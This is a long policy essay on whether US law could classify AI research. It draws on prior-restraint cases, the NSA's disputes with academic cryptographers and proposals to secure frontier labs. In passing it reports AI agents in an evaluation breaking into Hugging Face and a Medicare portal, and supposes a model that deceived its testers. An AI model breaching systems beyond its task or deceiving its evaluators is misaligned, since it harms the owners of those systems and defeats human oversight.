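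Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, whereas in 1971 the government had no statute that allowed it to stop the newspapers, a fact to which both White and Stewart gave weight. This difference matters for AI, and so can a statute's wording. Douglas had argued that the Espionage Act's ban on "communicating" defence information did not apply to newspapers, because Congress had used the word "publish" elsewhere in the same law. Warren read similar words in the Atomic Energy Act as covering a magazine. A law on AI secrets would be less open to challenge if Congress said plainly that it covered publication.

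White also foresaw that if courts decided these cases on secret evidence, their rulings would give little guidance to anyone else, because nobody could read what the government had or had not been allowed to suppress. This happened in the *Progressive* case when the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. Officials classified his reply, and MTSU reports that the defendants could not get permission to read it.

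### Which parts of AI research count as speech

Mark and Scher begin by asking what the First Amendment protects. Research papers are the easiest case. Courts have long protected academic freedom, so a university researcher's paper on AI would almost certainly count as speech. A company's paper probably would too, though a court might give commercial research less protection.

Computer code is harder, because people can read it and machines can run it. The leading case began as *Bernstein v. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper, two short computer programs and a set of English instructions. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and he would need a licence to export it in any of these forms, though it later exempted the paper. Under the rules that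 followed, putting encryption software on the internet could count as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority distinguished source code from object code. Programmers write and read source code, and a separate program translates it into object code, the instructions that a computer carries out. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code deserved no protection because it could control a machine, but the majority did not accept that having a practical use stops something from being speech. Bernstein's code also could not encrypt anything as it stood, because he had left out a component it needed.

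The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought this described a small minority of cases. Most people who want encryption code want it to protect their messages, and few could understand it. Nelson therefore saw exporting code as closer to handing over a tool than to speaking.

Mark and Scher apply the majority's distinction to AI. They argue that training algorithms are probably speech, because engineers write them in readable programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and learn many of them in graduate courses. A large model may have trillions of weights, and nobody discusses them individually or uses them to explain an idea to another person. Mark and Scher therefore compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect.

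In a footnote, the court expressed "no opinion" on object code because Bernstein's case did not involve any. The argument about weights is still plausible, but it relies on an analogy to object code, whose status the court left open. A lab could also answer that it publishes weights so other scientists can study the model, which looks more like sharing research data than selling a machine.

Neither side can rely on *Bernstein* as binding law, either. Almost five months after the ruling, the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Other appeals courts have since accepted that code can be both speech and a tool, and judges have often upheld limits on what software does. Mark and Scher cite rulings on files for 3D-printed guns as an example.

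The government would therefore have a better chance of restricting the release of weights than of restricting papers about how to train them. Even if a court treated a licensing requirement for releasing models as a limit on speech, Mark and Scher think the government might not have to prove immediate damage. They point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. But training methods have stronger constitutional protection than weights, and they are also harder to keep secret.

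### A ban on publishing, and who could impose it

Classifying a paper does not by itself restrain anyone. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *New York Times* got them, and the restraint came when the government went to court. But a classification scheme for private AI research would have little use unless officials could enforce it. Mark and Scher conclude that a ban on publishing such research would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

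If Congress instead required a licence to publish, courts would treat that as a prior restraint too, but they sometimes allow licensing if officials have clear criteria and decide quickly, and a court can review their decisions. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed on all of these points. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline if they referred the application to the president, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The Ninth Circuit also found that some cryptographers had started to censor themselves to avoid annoying the officials who would judge their next application.

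Better procedures might make a licensing system for finished models lawful. They would help less with a system for judging research papers by the information in them, which is much closer to what the government attempted in 1971 and 1979. Proposals to ban superintelligence research raise a somewhat different problem, because they would forbid the research itself as well as its publication.

The government could also let people publish and then prosecute them. White pointed out in 1971 that newspapers could defeat an injunction and still face criminal charges. A born-secret law for AI that relied on prison sentences would avoid the test for prior restraints, at least formally, though a defendant could still raise the First Amendment. Such a law would affect many researchers much as an injunction would, because few people would risk ten years in prison to test whether it was constitutional.

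Mark and Scher think the government would need a new law whichever method it chose. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. No existing statute clearly lets an agency classify private AI research. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to regulate AI, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher doubt that a court would interpret it to cover secrecy.

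A new law would not be enough if ordinary procedure then delayed the agency's rules for months. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 180, and review of the final rule 90 more. Approval of a standard form for collecting information from companies can take 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this. Rules that involve military or foreign affairs are already exempt from public comment, so a secrecy agency might not have to seek comment on its definitions, even from the academics whose papers the rules would cover. In the 1960s, public comments, especially from lawyers, exposed the faults in the Atomic Energy Commission's draft rule on private nuclear data.

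### Has AI caused the kind of harm the test requires?

If Congress passed such a law and the government asked a judge to block publication of an AI paper, the government would need evidence. Courts in the nuclear cases knew what a bomb could do. In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and that there might not be one before the courts had to rule.

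That premise is weaker now. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Information Age reported in November that in June another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government lawyer can now show a judge real break-ins by AI agents, rather than relying mainly on laboratory tests and forecasts as they would have a year earlier.

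But the break-ins would do little to help the government's case. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and neither incident did damage on anything like the scale of a bomb. More importantly, OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-ins, and neither happened because someone had published a paper. The incidents are good evidence for rules about how companies test and run their models, but a judge asked to suppress an article would want to know what harm *that article* would do.

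The new capabilities of 2026 give the government a stronger argument. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said they were withholding the methods. A paper with full instructions for breaking encryption that banks or armies still use would be much closer to a troopship's sailing date than any paper on training models. Even then, the government could have trouble showing that the harm was "immediate", since both companies said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public.

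A paper on a better training method would be far harder to suppress. For it to cause a catastrophe, another developer would have to use the method to train a dangerous model, the model's safeguards would have to fail, and someone would have to misuse the model or its developer would have to lose control of it. The government could argue that each step was possible, but it could hardly prove that publication would *surely* lead to catastrophe, and Brennan would have called the chain conjecture. Mark and Scher, who favour classification, accept that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

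Supporters of secrecy can reply with Warren's disparity of risk. If advanced AI could kill everyone, a court that waits for proof may act too late, and suppressing a few papers would do little harm by comparison. But this argument applies to any disaster that is large enough, however weak the evidence for it. It would also give the most power to the officials who hold the secret evidence and describe the danger to the judge. Warren believed cabinet members who predicted that Morland's article would help spread the hydrogen bomb, and nothing made public since 1979 supports their prediction.

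Under current law, the objection that the harm is speculative would probably defeat a general ban on publishing AI methods. It would be less likely to protect a paper containing working instructions for a biological weapon. A born-secret statute might therefore survive if it covered only a short list of results like these. But it would do little to preserve an American lead over China, because that lead depends mostly on general methods, which the statute would have to leave out.

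### People who sign away the right to publish

The government can much more easily restrict publication by people who have agreed in advance to let it review what they write. Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968 and signed a promise not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. After leaving, he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA in South Vietnam, without showing it to the agency first. The government sued, but conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

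The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against Snepp. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), it held by six votes to three, without hearing argument, that he had breached his position of trust. He had to hand over all his profits from the book, including about $60,000 in advances, and submit future manuscripts for review. He mainly argued that the agreement was an unlawful prior restraint. The majority answered in a footnote that he had signed voluntarily and that the agreement was a reasonable way to protect secrets. It accepted the lower courts' finding that his breach had irreparably harmed the government, but it did not apply the test from the Pentagon Papers case.

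Under the Court's ruling, authors can still publish unclassified information, and if an author and the agency cannot agree on a passage, the agency has to ask a court to block it. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought this protection was not enough. He argued that an agency could delay a critical book or press its author to soften it, and that knowing officials would read the manuscript could make an author more cautious.

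The government could make pre-publication review a condition of giving AI researchers clearance for classified work. It would not need a born-secret statute or have to prove in court that a paper threatened the nation. A researcher who wanted to keep working on the most advanced models might have little choice but to agree to the review.

*Snepp* may not apply in full to employees of a private company. The Court stressed that few government jobs involve as much trust as Snepp's, and it relied partly on a statute that required the CIA's director to protect intelligence sources and methods. No agency has a similar duty to protect AI research. But the Court said that the CIA could have placed reasonable limits on its employees even without a written agreement, which suggests that the Court would be reluctant to release people from an agreement they had signed.

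The agreements would most restrict the people who know most about how frontier models behave. A cleared researcher who left a lab believing that its model had deceived its testers might have to show the government an article about the deception before publishing it. If the article contained no secrets, the government would eventually have to approve it, but the lab could have released the model by then. If the researcher published without waiting, *Snepp* suggests that the government could punish them even though they had revealed nothing secret. An academic who had never held a clearance and discovered the same fault independently could publish it the same day.

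## Academic cryptography and the NSA, 1976 to 1999

The academics who took up cryptography in the 1970s were also free to publish what they found, because they had no clearances, had signed no secrecy agreements and had seen no secret papers. But the US government had long kept serious work on codes to itself, mostly inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. The NSA's attempts to control the academics' work are the nearest precedent for classifying AI algorithms, because the agency wanted to restrict mathematics that people outside government had worked out for themselves and that could be used without a material such as uranium. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the moment to what Los Alamos had been for physicists and the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA for biologists. Until then,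 mathematicians had been free of such controls.

### Public-key cryptography

Older ciphers use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so two people must share the key safely before they can write to each other. In public-key cryptography, each recipient has two keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the key the recipient publishes, but only the recipient's private key can unscramble it.

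Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published this idea in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, called RSA. They offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests, according to a history of the dispute by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

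Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the NSA's own history centre, recounts that mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found the idea several years before Diffie and Hellman, and that both agencies had kept it secret. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material, but it regarded their technique as classified. Under a born-secret rule, publishing it would have been a crime.

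### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on related work. He warned that articles and talks on cryptography might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

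Hellman had already asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Now he consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but warned that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to speak at the symposium. The lawyer advised against it, partly because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying the students' legal bills than his. In October they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work.

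The government took no action. In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas from private researchers. But the State Department did not publicly clarify the rules until February 1980, so for more than two years researchers had to rely on their own lawyers.

The Invention Secrecy Act gave the NSA clearer powers. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order forbidding him to explain the device to anyone except federal agents. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) reports that the order gave no reason or end date and mentioned no way to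 appeal. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew it in June 1978. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it without senior review, although the material had already appeared in print.

The second order was Inman's own decision. Carl Nicolai and three colleagues had invented the "phasorphone", which scrambled telephone and citizens' band radio conversations and cost about $100. Time reported that they turned down NSA offers of research contracts and then consulting work. When they applied for a patent, NSA officials disagreed about what to do, according to an internal NSA history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The agency's researchers and the staff who protected American communications opposed secrecy. One of their leaders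 argued that the device used well-known techniques and that it was too late to "close the door". The staff who intercepted foreign messages wanted an order. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". The government withdrew the order that October after another public row.

The senior review that Inman had introduced after the Davida case brought out the objections to secrecy, but they made no difference because he treated disagreement among the experts as a reason to classify. Under today's Executive Order 13526, officials must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need to do so.

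### Powers like those over atomic energy

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. He said the NSA would like the kind of authority over private work that the Atomic Energy Commission had. In a speech three months later, he explained that he feared academics would rediscover methods the NSA used to break foreign codes, leading foreign governments to improve their codes. Academics might also publish ideas that weakened the NSA's own equipment, which stayed in use for a long time. Wallerstein notes that some of it dated from soon after the Second World War.

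Inman proposed more safeguards than the Atomic Energy Act contained. The restrictions would cover only a "central core" of critical information. The government would have to prove its case and get a court's approval, perhaps from a special court that could hear secret evidence. The government would also have to compensate anyone who lost money because of the restrictions.

Davida doubted that anyone could define such a core. At a congressional hearing in March 1980, he said that theory and application were often almost the same thing in computer science, because a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine overnight. Inman conceded that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult and thought no system would work unless researchers agreed to it. He said the government had already examined everything the academics had produced so far, but he was more worried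 about what they might discover in the next ten years.

The evidence for any harm was secret. Inman testified that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication caused the country to lose vital information, but he could not describe them at a public hearing (House Committee on Government Operations, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, 1980). His fellow panellists, Davida and the historian David Kahn, could not check this claim.

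Inman's draft law was "dead on arrival", in the words of an NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. Congress wanted to free American companies from Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might limit academic freedom. Hellman thought a ban on publishing would have failed anyway, because researchers would have given a hundred talks before submitting a paper.

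The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not pay for parts of his project because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency would classify his results. The NSF gave him a grant that December, on the condition that he hold back for up to 60 days any results that might need classifying while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same condition in Rivest's grant and negotiated different wording.

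In these reviews, the NSA had already missed the most important project. It had approved an earlier proposal from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal history, the proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat. Officials screening AI proposals would have the same difficulty, since researchers seldom know in advance which project will produce a breakthrough.

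### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. None of the outside members sought a clearance, so Schwartz asked them to accept provisionally, without seeing the evidence, that open research could sometimes endanger national security. They voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint. They later rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

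The system they recommended in 1981 was voluntary at every stage. The NSA would announce which subjects concerned it, after consulting the scientific societies. An author could send it a paper on one of those subjects when submitting the paper to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, explaining them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the result. Only Davida dissented, arguing that a voluntary system could become a step towards a compulsory one.

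By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers to the NSA, which raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how these were resolved. The small number suggests that the NSA considered most academic cryptography harmless, although authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit, so the NSA may not have seen the papers it would have most wanted to stop. It worried in particular about a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough. Because journals received papers at the same time as the NSA, other people could be reading such a paper before the NSA had finished its review.

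The system lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as businesses found more and more uses for cryptography. It also worked only if nobody with a copy of a paper released it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle, who by then worked there, and the company agreed. But a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for open cryptography, who posted it on the internet.

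Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Few papers caused problems, and the NSA had the expertise to judge them. AI researchers publish many thousands of papers a year, and much of the expertise on frontier models belongs to the companies whose work the government would have to review.

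### Classified or unrestricted

Wallerstein's account was part of a National Academy of Sciences study of how much American technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. The study found that universities and open scientific communication were only a minor source of that technology. The Reagan administration drew on this finding in National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

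The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", unlike those of proprietary research and industrial development, which are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. If national security requires controls on federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify the research. Agencies must consider whether to classify it before awarding a grant. If they do not classify it, they may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

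That final phrase leaves a large gap, because export controls are based on statutes and can apply to unclassified information. The article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* called the phrase a loophole soon after the directive appeared.

The directive's central rule has survived. Aftergood (2008) reports that the Defense Department told its agencies to follow it in 2008, after complaints about restrictions added since the attacks of September 2001. The department reaffirmed it in 2010. The National Academies warn, however, that the newer category of "controlled unclassified information" has blurred the line between classified and open work. The government also checks more closely who does the research. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, reviews fundamental research proposals for security risks before funding them. A White House strategy published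 in August 2026 calls for automated vetting of proposals and continuous monitoring of federally supported projects, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

The directive would give some protection to an academic who studies deception in AI models with a federal grant, but not to a frontier lab working with its own money, because it covers only federally funded research and its definition leaves out proprietary work. A president could also withdraw the directive without asking Congress.

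### Encryption as an export

By the 1990s the main dispute had moved from papers to products. The NSA advised the State Department on licences to export encryption software. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the government had also used export rules to restrict academic work at open meetings inside the United States, since foreigners might learn of it there.

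From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Netscape, which made an early web browser, therefore sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, used spare computers to decrypt a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days.

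Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached users overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. His supporters later exported the program's source code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into a computer.

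In 1993 the Clinton administration tried another approach, the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which the government would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw that let users keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026) presents this as proof that a government safeguard can make users less secure, although the flaw left the encryption itself usable. Blaze, an outsider, had exposed a fault that the chip's official backers had not made public, and the administration eventually abandoned the chip.

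In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's controls to the Commerce Department's. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. In September 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, the administration announced that it would let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a single technical review. The new rules took effect in January 2000. The NSA had come to support looser controls by the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

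### What the public gained and the NSA lost

GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography allows an unusually direct comparison between secrecy and openness. Banks, shops and private citizens got no benefit from it while the two agencies kept it secret. After Diffie, Hellman and the RSA team published, companies built it into web browsers and payment systems, and by 2014 RSA protected most encrypted internet traffic.

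The export controls were meant to make foreigners' messages easier to read, but they also put Americans at risk, even fifteen years after the government relaxed them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys designed for 1990s exports, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

The NSA's losses are harder to measure, because the evidence Inman mentioned in 1980 remains secret. The best public evidence is his later statement to Corrigan-Gibbs that encryption spread more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less foreign traffic than it had projected. Inman had seen the secret evidence and had no obvious reason to play down the harm. But his explanation for the slow spread, that hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, fits the 1980s much better than the years since, when phones and messaging apps have encrypted messages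 automatically.

He had also changed his mind about the main danger. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he thought weak security at private companies could gravely harm the country. If he could decide again, he said, he would ask how quickly the academics could get their systems into use. Hellman had made a similar argument to Stanford's lawyer in 1977, but he later regretted how he had conducted the dispute because he felt he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right.

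Secrecy could still work for a particular technique. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and business, with the NSA's help. The designers knew of a powerful code-breaking method now called differential cryptanalysis and made the cipher resistant to it. At the NSA's request, IBM kept the method secret for about 16 years, until academics published it in 1990. The public got a stronger cipher in the meantime, but designers of other ciphers could not deliberately protect them against an attack they did not know about.

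The NSA also weakened the same cipher. It wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56, which made the cipher 256 times easier to break by trying every key. In 1979 Inman publicly called the allegation that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it "totally false". A Senate committee had already disclosed that the agency persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, but documents declassified decades later showed that it had pressed for an even shorter one. Castro describes a later case, revealed in 2013, in which the NSA secretly influenced a standard for generating keys. Such efforts suggest that the spread of encryption did threaten the NSA's access, and that the agency regained some of it in ways the public could not examine. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, a protest against new limits on AI code-breaking research, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) argues that the limits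 could give the NSA the control over academic work that it failed to get in the 1970s.

Few people without a stake in the dispute have ever seen the secret evidence. The main exception is the National Academies committee that published a report on encryption policy in 1996. Thirteen of its 16 members received clearances and classified briefings, and those 13 concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without the classified material. The full committee recommended relaxing the export controls.

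## Proposals to guard frontier labs like weapons programmes

People who want to guard AI research like a weapons programme worry mainly about theft, whereas the NSA in the 1970s was trying to stop academics from publishing. Frontier labs now keep most of their best methods secret, but supporters of guarding them think Chinese spies can steal these methods. They also think no company can keep out a determined state without government vetting and protection, and laws that punish leaks.

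### What would be secret, and who would decide

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known proposal in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him that spring, allegedly for leaking information, after he criticised the company's security in an internal memo. He expected American labs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human experts in most fields, within a few years. He thought superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, would follow and would decide any military competition.

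Aschenbrenner wanted to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets. He argued that stolen weights would do the most harm once a model could carry out AI research by itself, because the thief could use copies of it to develop a better one. Algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner, because the labs were already developing the methods they would use to build AGI. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, though perhaps only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a particular breakthrough.

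Under Aschenbrenner's plan, researchers would hold security clearances, work in the kind of guarded rooms that intelligence agencies use, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be as hard to enter as a military base. He thinks only the government could do this, because it can vet people intensively and imprison them for leaking. He cites an unnamed security expert who thinks China could probably still steal AGI weights from a private lab that had made a crash effort to protect them, if China made the theft its top priority. In the expert's view, getting the risk below 10% would take something close to a government project. Aschenbrenner does not explain in the chapter who would supervise it.

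*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on more than 100 interviews with lab staff, intelligence officers, data-centre builders and others to suggest how such a project could run. Harris and Harris founded Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks. They propose moving the research to new sites far from cities, where spies would find it harder to eavesdrop. Everyone on the project would need a clearance, but Harris and Harris consider the ordinary Top Secret process too slow and complain that investigators ignore useful public and commercial data. They would prefer private firms to do the checks, with an executive order giving the results official force.

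The Department of Energy, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, would probably supervise the Gladstone project, while the labs did the research. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage the project day to day. The department would monitor security, the researchers' ability to control the AI, and the chain of command. A training run likely to produce a weapon would need approval from several leaders with different responsibilities. Harris and Harris blacked out parts of their report, including some of what the project would do to slow down China.

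*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025), published in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, proposed a narrower plan that would leave most AI development unregulated. Arnold is a political scientist who has written about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. Under his plan, developers of intermediate-risk models would have to carry out safety evaluations and be open about them, while the state enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. A new classification system would treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and staff would need federal clearances. A model's risk tier would depend on abilities such as strategic planning and acting without human direction. A White House task force of lab executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers.

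Existing law would suit a government project better than it would suit Arnold's tiers. If the labs worked for the Department of Energy under contract, officials could classify the results under Executive Order 13526. Arnold's top tier would also cover research that companies pay for themselves, so it would probably need the new law that Mark and Scher describe.

### Officials and the nuclear comparison

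By 2026 senior officials were comparing AI to nuclear weapons too. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how common the comparison has become in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

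On 30 June 2026, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it would be "not misplaced" to call the most advanced models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026). Antipov (2026), writing for a Russian security news site in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* ("Neural networks equated with the atomic bomb"), reported that Ratcliffe linked strict controls to the risk that others would steal American models and use them against the United States. Ratcliffe repeated the comparison at a defence conference on 5 December.

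If AI is as dangerous as Ratcliffe thinks, the government has a reason to control it strictly, but it still has to decide which findings to keep secret and from whom. Gibbons points out that AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, are released to the public. Much of the harm she worries about would come after release, when large numbers of people use the models. Classifying the research would do little to prevent this harm if companies still sold the finished models.

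Others use the nuclear comparison to argue for more openness. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy plan from November, would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check their safeguards. The companies could still guard their weights, but the public would know the standards they had to meet.

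### How much a lead is worth

The case for secrecy as a way to stay ahead of China depends on four claims: that a longer lead is worth having, that China is eroding the American lead by theft, that secrecy would stop enough of the theft to matter, and that it would not slow American labs more than Chinese ones.

Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months on making a superintelligence safe before going further, but with a lead of only one or two months, it would have to race ahead and take enormous risks. Harris and Harris also want time to learn how to control such a system, and they add that if China built it first, Xi Jinping would control it without any democratic checks.

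The current American lead looks closer to months than years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Ratcliffe more recently assessed that the United States is ahead but that China has narrowed the gap in some areas, according to the Greek news report Enikos' *CIA* (2026). Comparisons of released models may miss part of the lead, because labs use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, and no public measurement covers the unreleased models of either country.

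A seven-month lead leaves little room for a six-month delay. For Aschenbrenner's safety argument to work, secrecy would therefore have to lengthen the American lead considerably.

Being ahead of China also does not give any one American lab time to spare, because a lab that stops for six months to work on safety will lose its customers if another American company is only weeks behind. A single national project could remove this pressure by bringing the labs together. Classification alone would leave them competing, and would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the leading lab was using its extra time for safety or for building the next model.

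### What is known about theft

Prosecutors have proved at least one serious theft from an AI company. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while secretly working with Chinese firms. According to the indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted the material into Apple's note-taking app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. If copying and pasting got past Google's security, other thieves may have gone unnoticed. But the files mostly covered the infrastructure for training models rather than training methods, and prosecutors won the case without any law classifying AI research.

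It can be hard to tell who is responsible for a breach. In another case, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design their models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government.

The strongest claims come from people who spoke anonymously. Harris and Harris write that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Harris and Harris advise assuming that China already knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have. Some of their sources had worked in counter-intelligence and may know of cases they cannot discuss. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace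 with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

Outsiders cannot check most of this, just as they could not check the secret evidence that Admiral Inman mentioned to Congress in 1980. Theft may also be more common than the lack of public cases suggests. Ladish (2024), who used to work on security at Anthropic, argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that victims never detect most attacks by states. He cites leaked NSA records that list many targets that never appeared in public reports of attacks.

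China's lag behind the American labs does not settle how much its spies are stealing. A shortage of chips could hold Chinese labs back even if they knew every American method, and DeepSeek's chief executive has called US chip export controls the main limit on Chinese progress. The lag could therefore look much the same whether the spies were taking everything or very little.

### What secrecy could stop

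Government secrecy has often failed against capable spies. Soviet agents got the design of the plutonium bomb out of Los Alamos. Ladish recounts that, more recently, Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working their way through the supply chain. They also took 22 million records from the government's files on people with security clearances, including details useful for blackmail. Giving officials access to AI labs also creates new risks. In July 2025 a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers.

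Aschenbrenner thinks the labs could still do much better than they do now. He notes that some trading firms manage to keep profitable secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. An AI lab could likewise restrict a new training method to a few dozen people and watch them closely. But trading firms mostly guard against competitors, who are less likely than the Chinese security services to threaten an employee's family.

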